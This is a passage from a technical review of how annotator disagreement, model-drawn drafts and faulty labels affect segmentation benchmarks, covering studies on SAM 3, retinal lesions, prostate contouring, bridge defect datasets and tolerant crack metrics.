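Their analysis of three datasets suggests that smaller objects cause the disagreement. Objects that only one of two annotators marked were systematically smaller than those that both marked.

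### Taking the best match

Voting and STAPLE each produce a single map, so they cannot treat two different answers as equally valid. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) keep the annotators' answers separate in *SAM 3*. SAM 3, a model from Meta, takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in an image. Some phrases have more than one reasonable interpretation. For example, one person may include the frame when outlining a "mirror" and another may not.

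For part of their benchmark, Carion and colleagues therefore had three people annotate each combination of image and phrase from scratch. They compare the model's output with all three annotations and keep the best score. To estimate human performance, they compare each pair of annotators and keep the best of the three scores.

This choice has a large effect on the main score, which runs up to 100 and combines the F1 of the masks with a measure of whether the model correctly judges that the object is present. On the items with three annotations, humans scored 76.2 when Carion and colleagues took the best pair for each item, but 55.5 when they took a random pair. On the whole of this part of the benchmark, SAM 3 scored 54.1, or 74% of the human score of 72.8, with both scores based on the best match.

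The comparison slightly favours the humans. When three people answer yes or no to whether an object is present, at least two of them must agree. A fourth person may disagree with all three, which happens one time in eight if people split evenly on the question. A model that behaved exactly like another human annotator could therefore score below the human figure.

Best-match scoring is a sensible way to handle an ambiguous phrase because it rewards a model for following one complete interpretation. A model that outlines the mirror either with or without its frame can get full credit, while one that includes half the frame matches neither annotator well.

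Scoring a model against the annotator it matches best is less suitable for overlooked defects. Suppose two of three inspectors mark a faint crack and the third overlooks it. A model that also misses the crack matches the third inspector and gets a perfect score. The model can also score well without being consistent, by matching a strict annotator on one image and a lenient one on the next. Adding annotators, even careless ones, can raise its score but never lower it.

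Scoring a map against the annotator it matched best would not have solved the problem with the fissure labels either. The F1 between any two of the thirteen annotators' maps was at most about 0.60, so a fourteenth map of the same quality would probably score poorly even by this method.

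## Retinal lesions: three specialists and computer-drawn first drafts

The thirteen people who mapped the fissures each started from an unmarked image. To save time, many medical teams now have experts correct a first draft drawn by a model. Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues (2026), in *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, measured how well eye specialists agree with one another under each method.

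Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, and screening programmes look for the damage in photographs of the back of the eye. Three senior retina specialists marked four types of lesion on 51 such photographs, most of which showed mild disease:

- microaneurysms, which are tiny round swellings of the capillaries and an early sign of damage
- haemorrhages, where blood has leaked into the retina
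- hard exudates, which are fatty deposits
- cotton-wool spots, which are pale patches with blurred edges

The specialists received this list and no other guidelines. They chose how finely to draw, how far to zoom in and whether to enhance the image. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues left these choices open because they wanted to expose every source of disagreement. The specialists would probably have agreed more if they had been given clear instructions.

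The IoU between pairs of specialists averaged 0.16, and on half of the images it was between 0.075 and 0.219.

### Presence, class and outline

Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues also compared the maps lesion by lesion to separate the causes. They counted a lesion as found by two specialists if their masks shared at least one pixel. By this measure, 38% of the lesions were marked by only one specialist, and agreement varied widely between lesion types.

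| Lesion type | F1 for detection | Found by all three | IoU of outlines for shared lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microaneurysms | 0.37 | 10% | 0.40 |
| Haemorrhages | 0.36 | 35% | 0.54 |
| Microaneurysms and haemorrhages as one class | 0.63 | 52% | not reported |
| Hard exudates | 0.71 | 57% | 0.45 |
| Cotton-wool spots | 0.42 | not reported | 0.58 |

The third row shows that much of the apparent disagreement about whether a red lesion was present was about its class. When two specialists both marked a red lesion, they gave it the same class only 51% of the time. They agreed on the class of 45% of these lesions when they were under 20 pixels wide and 85% when they were over 30 pixels.

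Specialist 1 classified 61% of red lesions as haemorrhages, while specialists 2 and 3 classified 77% and 88% as microaneurysms. Specialists 1 and 2 later reviewed their conflicting cases together and still could not agree. Their conflicting labels are therefore disputes rather than oversights, and the photographs may not contain enough information to settle them. Doctors can reliably distinguish the two types only by angiography, which shows a dye passing through the vessels. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues recommend merging the classes when only photographs are available.

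The mean IoU of 0.47 in the abstract measures something narrower than the 0.16. The researchers calculated the 0.47 after removing every lesion that only one specialist had marked, so it shows how well the outlines match when at least two specialists agree that a lesion is there.

The lesions they erased contained about a quarter of the marked pixels. Removing a quarter of each map would raise a pooled IoU of 0.16 to only about 0.23, so the rest of the increase probably comes from averaging. If two specialists mark no cotton-wool spots in common in an image, they score 0 for that type in the first calculation, but the second can leave the image out.

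Small errors of position are enough to explain an IoU near 0.47. The centres of two specialists' masks for the same lesion were typically a third of its diameter apart. Two circles of equal size, offset by a third of their diameter, have an IoU of 0.41.

### Contrast, brush size and dust

Interviews with the specialists showed that some of the differences came from the equipment. Specialist 1 turned on contrast enhancement more often than either colleague when looking for red lesions, and marked four times as many haemorrhages per image. Contrast enhancement did not explain the disagreements over lesion class, because specialist 1 chose the same classes without it.

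The drawing tool's default brush was a circle 10 pixels wide. Specialists 1 and 2 rarely made it smaller, so many of the lesions they drew were exactly 10 pixels wide. If a microaneurysm is really 6 pixels wide, one dab of this brush makes a mask with nearly three times the lesion's area, and a model that outlined the lesion perfectly would have an IoU of 0.36 with that mask. A shared default can also make two annotators seem to agree about a lesion's size when neither has measured it. Lepetit-Aimon, Boucher and colleagues (2024), in *MAPLES-DR*, had noticed the same effect while building the dataset from which the 51 photographs came, so they added a brush whose size varies with stylus pressure.

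Some of the microaneurysms that specialists 1 and 3 had marked turned out to be dust on the camera lens. Dust appears at the same coordinates in photographs of different patients, but a lesion would not. In 638 photographs from the same source, the researchers used this test to find 1,767 specks that could be mistaken for microaneurysms.

Specialist 1 marked as many lesions as the other two combined, which could reflect sharper eyes, a lower threshold for marking a lesion, or both. Some of the extra marks may be real lesions that the others would have seen with more contrast, and some may be dust. A majority vote removes any real lesions along with the dust, while a map that accepts every mark keeps both. Checking the coordinates can identify dust without relying on anyone's opinion, but the paper does not report how many of the marks made by only one specialist were dust.

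Individual specialists may also be inconsistent. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues compared the new maps with ones the same specialists had made for MAPLES-DR two years earlier. The differences were about as large as those between specialists. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the earlier maps started from computer drafts.

### Disease grades

Screening guidelines grade the disease partly by counting lesions, so disagreement about lesions could lead to different diagnoses. When Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues applied simplified Canadian guidelines to the masks, specialist 1's masks led to a more severe grade than the reference for 32 of the 51 images, and specialist 3's led to a milder grade for 9. Most of these differences came from the number of haemorrhages.

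The same specialists agreed much more when they graded the photographs by eye. Gwet's AC2, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.92 for these grades and 0.74 for grades calculated from the masks. Specialist 1 became the least likely of the three to overestimate severity. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues suggest that clinicians judge the whole image instead of applying the counting rules literally.

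Agreement on grades is easier because there are only a few grades, and 37 of the 51 images had the same reference grade. AC2 can also count neighbouring grades as partial agreement. The three specialists agreed on the grade for 122 of the 198 images in MAPLES-DR (62%). Still, the results suggest that a low IoU between two lesion maps does not necessarily mean different diagnoses.

### Can a model agree with experts better than they agree with each other?

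Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues compare the specialists' IoU of 0.16 with the 0.43 that a basic model reached on MAPLES-DR. They say that models appear to reproduce expert annotations more closely than the experts do.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because the model had an easier target. The MAPLES-DR labels for microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates were corrected computer drafts. According to Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues' 2024 paper, annotators drew only about a quarter of the lesion pixels by hand, and the rest came unchanged from the draft. One specialist handled most of the red lesions and another most of the bright ones. For each of these two groups, the model therefore trained mostly on one specialist's corrections to one program's drafts, and its test labels came from the same source. A fairer comparison would score the model against each specialist's hand-drawn maps,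 using images it had not trained on.

The 2026 paper also cites IoU scores of 0.55 to 0.65 for the top entries in IDRiD, a public contest on retinal lesions. IDRiD's *First Results and Analysis* ranks the entries by the area under the precision-recall curve, not by IoU. Three of the leading entries average 0.65, 0.65 and 0.55 on that measure across the four lesion types, so the cited range probably comes from those averages. If so, the range can't be compared with 0.16 either.

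But a model can exceed human agreement even in a fair test. Suppose each annotator independently has an 80% chance of marking a certain faint spot. Two annotators give the same answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always marks the spot agrees with each of them 80% of the time. The model scores higher because it always gives the most common answer, without the annotators' random variation. In this example the ceiling is 80%, well above human agreement.

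Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this with simulated annotators. Two annotators labelled items using the same probabilities, and a simple model trained on their labels. The model's F1 against the annotators averaged 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58.

In further simulations, one annotator was stricter than the other, and this increased the model's lead. Suppose one annotator marks every spot with a suspicion score above 4, the other marks those above 6, and the model learns a cut-off of 5. The annotators disagree about every spot between 4 and 6, but the model disagrees with each of them about only some of those spots. This would be true even if 5 were not the correct cut-off.

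Richie and colleagues tried 27 combinations of conditions in which the model's answers had no random variation, and human agreement was higher in only one. In that case, the annotators were consistent, shared a threshold and relied heavily on information that the model lacked.

A high score may also mean that the model has learned one team's habits, as the micrograph models may partly have done. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) found this explanation likely for recordings of brain activity. It reports that models exceeded the usual level of agreement between experts on a dataset labelled by a single team. On a related dataset, where the researchers expected the usual level of agreement, the models only approached the top of the 82–88% range reported for experts.

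Models can also learn the drawing style of their training labels. *That Label's Got Style* (2023) found that models trained on a mixture of close and loose outlines tended to draw objects larger than the close outlines did.

Human agreement is still a useful reference point. It had a correlation of 0.48 with the model's score in Richie and colleagues' first simulation, so when agreement is poor, the model's score will probably be low too. But a model that scores above human agreement may have averaged out random errors, settled between two thresholds or copied a house style. None of these would correct a mistake that all the annotators share.

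### Correcting a computer's draft

In the second phase of the retinal study, specialist 1 and two junior retinologists corrected draft labels for 16 of the 51 images. The drafts came from a model trained on three other public datasets. The average IoU between the annotators rose to 0.71.

Much of this increase came from copying. The annotators corrected the outlines of only four of the draft lesions they kept and left 444 unchanged. Two copies of the same outline always match perfectly, so the higher IoU is weak evidence that the annotators would have drawn similar boundaries themselves.

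The annotators also kept most of the draft's lesions. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues report that 9% of them were deleted by at least one annotator, and that 90% of the lesions in the corrected maps came from the draft. The annotators added 49 lesions by hand, but no two people added the same one. Of the 37 draft lesions that somebody deleted, only nine were deleted by more than one person. The added and deleted lesions were probably the hardest cases, but they suggest that the annotators still usually disagreed when they changed the draft.

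Personal habits still affected the labels when annotators started from the draft. Specialist 1 added 20 haemorrhages, roughly doubling the number in the draft, while the two juniors added only one in total. The annotators also removed 13 of the 14 cotton-wool spots that the model had proposed.

The comparison between 0.16 and 0.71 has other weaknesses. Two of the three annotators changed between the phases, and the replacements were less experienced. The paper also doesn't report how well the original specialists had agreed on the 16 images.

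It is hard to tell whether the annotators kept so much because the draft was good or because they trusted it too readily. When specialists corrected the older drafts for MAPLES-DR, they erased more than half of the haemorrhages, 40% of the microaneurysms and 35% of the exudates. But that team had set its model to mark too much, expecting people to find it easier to delete a false lesion than to notice a missing one.

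### Better agreement, but not always better labels

People who start from a suggestion tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. To measure how much this harms accuracy, researchers need to have the same people work with and without a draft, and judge the results against a separate standard.

In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two experienced cancer doctors outlined the prostate on CT scans by hand. Two months later, they corrected a commercial program's outlines for the same patients. A panel of three experts drew a consensus outline for comparison.

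| Dice score for the prostate | Drawn by hand | Corrected draft |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 against doctor 2 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Doctor 1 against the consensus | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Doctor 2 against the consensus | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The doctors agreed better with each other when they corrected the draft than when they drew by hand, but their outlines were further from the consensus. Their edits did improve the draft, which had scored only 0.74 against the consensus before correction. The corrected outlines were consistently too small in the middle of the prostate. For the bladder, whose edges are clearer, the corrected drafts were at least as close to the consensus as the hand-drawn outlines.

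Arjmandi and colleagues point out that the doctors may have accepted some flaws deliberately because they judged the outlines good enough for treatment. These flaws affect the ground truth used to test a model in the same way as accidental ones.

An experiment in pathology measured how strongly a bad suggestion affects an expert's estimate. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people made an estimate, saw an AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. The researchers fitted the final answers with a formula. When the AI was further from the truth than the person's first estimate, it was:

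final answer = 2.23 + 0.64 × own estimate + 0.30 × AI prediction

A person who first estimated 20 and then saw a prediction of 60 would be expected to answer about 33. People gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.74 when it was better than their own estimate, so they could tell good advice from bad, but not well enough to ignore the bad advice.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people left more errors in AI-generated labels when they had to correct every label they rejected. The same could happen with lesion maps, because redrawing an outline takes longer than accepting it.

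Frequent editing does not rule out anchoring either. In a study of video labelling, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), annotators accepted only 24% of the draft segments unchanged. The researchers caution that the annotators may still have based their edits on the boundaries and categories the model proposed.

### Testing a similar model on corrected drafts

Anchoring gives an advantage to the model that drew the draft, and to any model that makes similar mistakes. Suppose the images contain 100 real lesions. The draft model marks 80 of them and mistakes 10 specks of dust for lesions. The annotators delete five of the specks and add five of the 20 lesions the model missed. The ground truth now contains 85 real lesions and five specks.

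A rival model also finds 80 real lesions and marks 10 specks. But it finds the recorded and unrecorded lesions at the same rate, and none of its specks are in the ground truth.

| | Draft model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision against the corrected draft | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Recall against the corrected draft | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| F1 against the corrected draft | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| F1 against the truth | 0.84 | 0.84 |

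The models are equally accurate, but using the corrected draft as ground truth makes the model that drew the original draft look much better. A pixel score would widen the gap, because the ground truth also contains that model's outlines.

A model that shares training data with the draft model could get some of the same advantage. Such overlap is common. *In search of truth* (Giebeler, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models that outline organs and bones on CT scans, five of which had trained on the same dataset.

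Something similar can happen when researchers test whether AI helps people. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without advice from a model. The model had trained on labels from the same public source as the test labels. Measured against the test labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the advice.

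A separate panel of one radiologist and two trainees considered 23 of the X-rays too uncertain to classify. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8% with the advice, which could be due to chance. Baltay and colleagues explain that when the model and the labels share an error, a student who repeats it is marked correct and one who spots it is marked wrong. The panel was also an imperfect standard, since its members often disagreed before they discussed the images. A test on 27 X-rays can also easily miss a small benefit.

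The safest remedy is to have annotators draw the test labels without seeing a draft, even if they use drafts to label training images faster. If that is too expensive, a team could hide the draft on a random sample of test images and check whether the model's score falls on them. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues suggest another experiment, having annotators correct several different drafts and comparing the corrections. If the corrected labels differ in the same ways as the drafts, the drafts have anchored the annotators.

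## Bridge inspection: quality control of defect masks and the problem of thin cracks

Test labels need checking even when annotators draw them from scratch. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Farronato, Avogaro and colleagues (2026) describe how they checked the labels in a public dataset of structural damage. Over five years, they collected 12,896 photographs, mainly of European bridges, and cut them into about 150,000 tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The masks cover six classes: cracks, net-cracks (meshes of connected cracks), cracks with mineral deposits, rust, algae, and spalling, where pieces of the surface have broken away.

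An outside company drew the masks, and machine-learning researchers trained by civil engineers, mostly at the infrastructure owner Sund & Bælt, reviewed them. Farronato and colleagues then trained 17 models on the tiles. The best had a mask average precision of only 24% across all classes, and none reached 9% on cracks. The paper presents these scores as a weakness of current models, but faulty labels could also have lowered them.

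### A trial with several annotators

Early in the project, several non-experts independently labelled some of the same images. Their recognition quality was 25% and their segmentation quality was 68%. *Panoptic Segmentation* (Kirillov, He and colleagues, 2018) introduced these two scores, along with their product, panoptic quality. To compare two annotators, an evaluator treats one person's masks as the ground truth and the other's as predictions, and matches masks whose IoU exceeds 0.5. Recognition quality is the F1 score of this matching, and segmentation quality is the average IoU of the matched pairs. The trial's panoptic quality was therefore about 17%. At a recognition quality of 25%, if two annotators had marked 100 defects each, only 25 would have matched. On three datasets of everyday scenes, Kirillov and colleagues found a recognition quality of 71–82% and a segmentation quality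 of 80–86% between two rounds of human labelling, although they warn against comparing datasets.

Farronato and colleagues conclude that their annotators disagreed about whether a defect was present, not about where its boundary lay. However, segmentation quality and recognition quality don't fully separate these questions. Segmentation quality includes only pairs of masks with an IoU above 0.5, so it can never fall below 50%. If two people trace the same thin crack slightly apart, their masks may overlap too little to match, and recognition quality then counts them as two different defects.

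Still, differences in outlines alone are unlikely to explain a score of 25%. Cracks make up 59% of the defects in the finished dataset. Suppose that the trial images had the same mix, and that the annotators found all the same cracks but never traced them closely enough to match. For every 100 defects, all 25 matches would then come from the 41 that aren't cracks, leaving 16 of those (39%) without a match. Most of these other defects are patches, which don't need very fine tracing to reach an IoU above 0.5. The reviewers also found later that the remaining ambiguous cases were mostly about whether a defect was present, such as whether a dark line was a crack or a shadow.

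After the trial, Farronato and colleagues gave up on combining several people's labels, because a vote among non-experts cannot replace expertise. But they had not tested experts, so nobody knows how well independent engineers would agree on these images.

### Guidelines, pilots and audits

The company's annotators worked from written guidelines that defined each class and showed examples of real defects and common look-alikes. The guidelines had separate versions for different cameras and types of structure. When annotators reported an ambiguous case, the team settled it with the engineers and added it to the guidelines as an example.

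For each new combination of image source and structure, the company first labelled a pilot of 10 to 50 images. Once the reviewers had approved the pilot, the annotators labelled full batches of about 500 to 1,000 images. The company checked each batch itself, and then the reviewers examined 10% of the images. If more than 10% of the defects in the sample were invented, or more than 10% were omitted, the reviewers sent the whole batch back. Otherwise they corrected the errors and accepted it. In the first five batches the reviewers examined every image, partly to test whether a 10% sample was representative.

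Eight of the 15 batches failed their first audit, even though they had passed the company's own check and the reviewers had approved a pilot for each type. Error rates in these batches reached 49% for invented defects and 42% for omitted ones. After corrections and further audits, the accepted batches averaged about 3% invented and 4% omitted defects. The rates were below 1% in the clearest cases, but omissions reached 10% in the most ambiguous ones, such as rust and algae that are easy to miss.

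### What a 10% audit can measure

Farronato and colleagues calculated the final error rates from the last audit of each batch and assumed that the unreviewed 90% of images had the same rates. A 10% sample contains 50 to 100 images, or roughly 400 to 800 defects at the dataset's average of eight per image. If errors were independent, an observed rate of 4% among 400 defects would have a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because an annotator who misses one faint defect in an image is likely to miss others there.

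A single audit gives little information about the error rate for rare classes. Cracks with mineral deposits make up 1.6% of all defects, so a typical sample would contain 6 to 13, and one error would change their error rate by 8 to 16 percentage points. Pooling the batches helps, but Farronato and colleagues do not publish error rates for each class.

The review also counts an omission only if a reviewer notices it, and a larger sample would not solve this problem. Suppose a batch contains 100 real defects and the annotators miss eight. If the reviewers spot half of those, they will report an omission rate of about 4% when the true rate is 8%. The reviewers probably missed some of the same defects as the annotators, because they used the same guidelines and could have been anchored by the masks they were checking. To estimate how many defects both groups missed, someone would have to search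 a sample of images from scratch.

The reviewers' work led to 47,795 corrections in 2,922 images, or about 16 per image. Those images make up 23% of the dataset. Eight rejected batches of at least 500 images each would contain at least 4,000 images, so either some rejected batches were smaller or many of their images needed no correction. Farronato and colleagues say that none of the high first-pass error remains in the released data, but checking a sample cannot establish that.

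### Comparing masks before and after correction

Farronato and colleagues also compared the released masks in the relabelled batches with their uncorrected versions. The average IoU was 0.975 for cracks, 0.991 for rust and 0.918 for net-cracks. Boundary IoU, which compares only the pixels within a 3-pixel band around the outline, was 0.974 for cracks but only 0.786 for net-cracks, which annotators mark as filled patches with no obvious edge.

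These figures measure how much the reviewers and annotators changed, not how closely two experts would agree. A mask that nobody edits has an IoU of 1 between the two versions. If the corrections left 90% of the crack masks unchanged and redrew the rest with an average IoU of 0.75, the overall average would be 0.975. Unedited outlines inflated the agreement on the corrected retinal drafts in the same way. Invented and omitted defects do not affect the comparison, because they have a mask in only one version.

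Boundary IoU is no stricter than ordinary IoU for a very thin crack. If the crack is at most 6 pixels wide, all of it lies within 3 pixels of its outline, so both scores count the same pixels. This may be why the two figures for cracks are almost identical.

### Could label errors explain the low scores?

At the audited error rates, the labels contain about 96 of every 100 real defects, plus three invented ones. Against these labels, a model that outlined every real defect perfectly and marked no sound concrete would get 96 hits, four false alarms and three misses, giving it a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.97. If the four false alarms were spread evenly through its confidence ranking, its average precision would be about 0.93.

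Errors of presence at the audited rates would lower a perfect model's score by about 7 points, but the best real model scored 24%, which is 76 points short of perfect. If a batch had both of the worst rates from the first audit, 49% invented and 42% omitted, a perfect model would score about 30%. Errors of presence could therefore explain the 24% on their own only if the released labels were even worse than such a batch.

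However, the audit does not cover every omission. The annotators labelled whole photographs, which Farronato and colleagues then cut into tiles for scoring the models. In the process, they removed the label from any piece of a defect that had less than 5% of the defect's original area. If a crack of even width runs 5,000 pixels across a photograph, a tile can show up to 250 pixels of it without a label, and marking that piece counts as a false alarm. The smallest labelled defects in the tiles cover about 500 pixels, although the full photographs contain smaller ones. Farronato and colleagues don't report how often a visible piece lost its label.

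They also removed photographs without a defect before labelling began. If they overlooked a faint defect in one of these, it never reached the annotators or the audit. The test could therefore contain fewer faint defects than inspectors see on real bridges, although this cannot lower a model's score.

The strongest evidence about cracks comes from comparing boxes with masks. The table gives average precision, in percent, for four of the models.

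| | Cracks, boxes | Cracks, masks | All classes, boxes | All classes, masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask DINO | 31.3 | 3.0 | 29.0 | 20.4 |
| YOLOv26, largest version | 34.1 | 8.9 | 32.7 | 21.0 |
| RF-DETR, small version | 38.3 | 1.3 | 36.2 | 18.2 |
| EoMT with DINOv3 | 28.4 | 4.7 | 32.9 | 24.2 |

If annotators omit or invent a crack, both its box and its mask are wrong, so such errors can't explain the gap between RF-DETR's scores of 38.3% on boxes and 1.3% on masks. The cause must lie in the model's or the annotators' outlines, or in how thin shapes are scored. The models' outlines clearly matter, since YOLOv26 scored nearly seven times as high as RF-DETR on the same crack masks.

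### One pixel off a thin crack

If a model draws a straight crack at the right width but shifts it sideways, the IoU depends only on the width w and the shift s:

IoU = (w − s) / (w + s)

If two masks of a crack 3 pixels wide are offset by 1 pixel across its width, they share 2 pixels of width and together cover 4, so their IoU is 0.5.

| Width of the defect | Shifted by 1 pixel | Shifted by 2 pixels | Shifted by 3 pixels |
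|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 10 pixels | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 100 pixels | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Farronato and colleagues average the precision over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A model that found every 3-pixel crack but drew each one shifted sideways by one pixel would pass only the 0.5 threshold at best, so its average precision would be at most 10%. A box 500 pixels wide with the same one-pixel shift has an IoU of 0.996 and passes all ten.

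Crack scores of 1–9% could therefore come from models that trace hairline cracks to within about a pixel or from models that trace them badly. The labels could also be off by a pixel. If a second expert traced some of the test cracks, scoring those tracings against the released masks would show what score a careful human would get.

Under the guidelines, annotators drew cracks as thin polygons, and the team derived the width afterwards, so the masks may be wider or narrower than the visible cracks. If they are, a model that outlined a visible crack exactly would lose points. This could have lowered the crack score of SAM3, Meta's phrase-prompted model, which Farronato and colleagues tested without training it on their data. Even when they gave SAM3 the correct box around each defect, its mask score was 1.9% for cracks, compared with 56% for algae.

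In *SAM3-LoRA*, a study of tunnel linings and concrete surfaces, Malaisree, Youwai and colleagues (2026) argue that scores that count individual defects understate performance on thin structures. If a model leaves a small gap in the middle of a crack, each half has an IoU below 0.5 with the whole crack, so the evaluator records two false alarms and a miss even though the model marked nearly every pixel correctly. The same can happen when annotators draw a branching crack as one defect and the model marks it as three.

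### Scoring with a distance tolerance

To avoid penalising small shifts, many evaluators count a predicted pixel as correct if it lies close enough to a labelled crack. *Distribution-aware Noisy-label Crack Segmentation* (2024) describes an allowance of 2 to 5 pixels as usual, because people trace cracks differently. Evaluators apply this allowance through dilation, which expands a shape by a fixed distance in every direction.

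*Centerline-Guided Multi-Class Road Surface Segmentation* (2026) gives simple formulas for road centrelines. If P is the predicted line, G is the labelled line and D dilates a line by 2 pixels, then:

Tolerant precision = |P ∩ D(G)| / |P|

Tolerant recall = |G ∩ D(P)| / |G|

In *OmniCrack30k*, Benz and Rodehorst (2024) combine the two directions into a single score for cracks. They first thin both masks to lines one pixel wide. A pixel on the labelled line is a hit if the predicted line passes within the tolerance, and a miss otherwise. A pixel on the predicted line is a false alarm if it is too far from the labelled line. The centreline IoU is the number of hits divided by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses.

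Their benchmark combines about 30,000 images from 20 datasets. The table gives the centreline IoU, in percent, of two models on the validation images.

| Tolerance | nnU-Net | Mask2Former |
|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 16.2 | 5.7 |
| 1 pixel | 38.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 pixels | 58.5 | 46.0 |
| 16 pixels | 67.9 | 68.8 |
| 128 pixels | 74.0 | 83.4 |

Allowing a single pixel of error more than doubles both scores, so much of the apparent error under strict scoring is a slight difference in position. The tolerance also affects the ranking, with nnU-Net well ahead at 4 pixels and Mask2Former slightly ahead at 16. A tolerance of 128 pixels is meaningless for the many benchmark images that are only 256 pixels wide, because a line down the middle would be within tolerance of almost everything in the image. Benz and Rodehorst settle on 4 pixels as a compromise and say the choice is debatable.

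Even with a small tolerance, some real mistakes do not lower the score. *Centerline-Guided Multi-Class Road Surface Segmentation* warns that several nearby pixels can match and that the score does not test whether a route is connected. With a 2-pixel tolerance, a model could mark only every fifth pixel along a straight line and get full precision and recall. One predicted line between two parallel cracks 4 pixels apart could match both. Centrelines also have no width, so the score does not drop if a model draws a 3-pixel crack as a 21-pixel band along the same line, although engineers use width to judge a crack's severity.

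### IoU with a buffer zone

Ye, Mozafarian and colleagues (2026), in *Automated multi-category tunnel damage detection and report generation*, wanted a tolerant score that also works for patches of damage with blurred edges. They surround each labelled boundary with a buffer zone in which differences don't count as errors. Let D be the ground-truth mask expanded by the width of the buffer and E the same mask shrunk by that width. Predicted pixels inside D are hits, and those outside it are false alarms. Only pixels in the core E can be misses. Written with these masks, the score is:

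IoUb = |P ∩ D| / (|P| + |E \ P|)

Here P is the predicted mask and E \ P is the part of the core that the model left blank. In an example from Ye and colleagues, the predicted boundary stays entirely within the buffer, giving an ordinary IoU of 0.69 and an IoUb of 1.

This works for a large damp patch, but not for a thin crack. Ye and colleagues use a buffer of 5 pixels for cracks and 15 for other damage. Shrinking a crack by 5 pixels from each side leaves an empty core unless the crack is more than about 10 pixels wide. With an empty core, no pixel can count as missed, so IoUb is the same as precision. Suppose a crack is 1,000 pixels long and a model marks only 10 pixels of its length. IoUb is still 1 if that fragment lies within the buffer.

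The published results fit this explanation. With the buffer, pixel recall for cracks was exactly 1.000 in both tests, and precision equalled IoUb, at 0.231 and 0.126. Ye and colleagues take this recall to mean that the model detected every annotated crack at pixel level, but without the buffer, recall was only 0.205 in one test and 0.630 in the other.

The same flaw affects their scores for individual cracks. For Mask2Former, average recall rose from 0.062 with ordinary IoU to 0.636 with the buffer, while average precision rose only from 0.003 to 0.092. Some of the increase in recall is justified, because ordinary IoU penalises errors on thin shapes so heavily, but some may come from counting short fragments as complete detections. A safer version would keep the buffer for false alarms but count misses along the centreline, as Benz and Rodehorst do, so that a long undetected stretch would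 still lower the score.

Neither a buffer nor a distance tolerance helps when annotators leave out a crack altogether. Ye and colleagues noticed that their model detected some cracks missing from the ground truth, and each of these would still count as a false alarm.

### Training on cracks that annotators overlooked

Xu, Zou and Okatani (2023) tested whether omitted or invented cracks do more harm in *How Do Label Errors Affect Thin Crack Detection by DNNs*. They put errors into the training labels and kept the test labels clean, so their results do not show how far faulty test labels distort a score.

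Xu and colleagues used photographs of concrete bridges in which each crack was labelled as a line one pixel wide. To create random label errors, they erased all the crack labels from some image patches or pasted crack labels from one patch into another. To create more realistic errors, they blurred the images to imitate photographs taken from further away. The correct labels marked only the cracks that an annotator could still see in the blurred image. Labels made from the sharp original included cracks that had become invisible, and labels made from an even blurrier copy left out some that were still visible.

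The table shows the F1 on clean test labels after the researchers had put errors into 40% of the training patches.

| | Clean labels | Random omissions | Random inventions | Realistic omissions | Realistic inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet | 0.950 | 0.859 | 0.884 | 0.785 | 0.914 |
| U-Net | 0.882 | 0.710 | 0.742 | 0.563 | 0.803 |

Omissions did more harm than inventions in every comparison, and the difference was much larger for the realistic errors. Random omissions did less harm than omissions that consistently affected faint targets, as with the brain tumour masks that Vorontsov and Kadoury altered. Realistic inventions, however, did less harm than random ones. A mixture of omissions and inventions could do less harm than either kind alone. With realistic errors in 30% of the patches, U-Net scored 0.713 when all were omissions, 0.836 when all were inventions, and 0.854 when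 a third were omissions and the rest inventions.

The scoring rule may understate the harm from omissions. Xu and colleagues counted every predicted pixel within a 3-pixel tolerance as a hit, but counted misses along the one-pixel line. If a model finds half of a 100-pixel crack and marks it with a band 7 pixels wide, it gets 350 hits and 50 misses, so its recall is 0.875 instead of 0.5. The score therefore drops too little when a model has learned to overlook cracks.

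Xu and colleagues also tested only patches that contained at least one labelled crack. They argue that these patches are still mostly sound concrete. However, a model trained on invented cracks could raise further false alarms on the patches they left out.

Tracing cracks roughly did much less damage than omitting them. When Xu and colleagues replaced the exact crack lines in the training labels with straight segments, using a quarter as many points as the line had pixels, HRNet's F1 fell from 0.950 to 0.931. With 1% as many points, it was still 0.883. Annotators making training labels would do better to spend their time looking for faint cracks than following every bend in the obvious ones.

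## Object detection benchmarks labelled a second time

Penquitt and colleagues paid for 5,000 hours of work to label four public benchmarks again, mostly from scratch, and published the results in September 2026. Two of them, COCO and Pascal VOC, contain everyday photographs, and the other two, KITTI and Cityscapes, contain street scenes filmed from a car. The annotators drew boxes around familiar objects such as people, cars and chairs, not masks around defects. The bridge team, by contrast, could check only a sample of its labels, and its reviewers started from the existing masks.

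Some of these findings also apply to defect masks. Missing labels distort precision and recall in the same way for boxes and masks, and annotators tend to overlook small targets in both. The error rates do not transfer to defect masks, because most people will recognise a chair once someone points to it, but inspectors may keep disagreeing about a faint scratch. Box labels also cannot be used to measure how accurately a model traces an outline.

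### Points, boxes and votes

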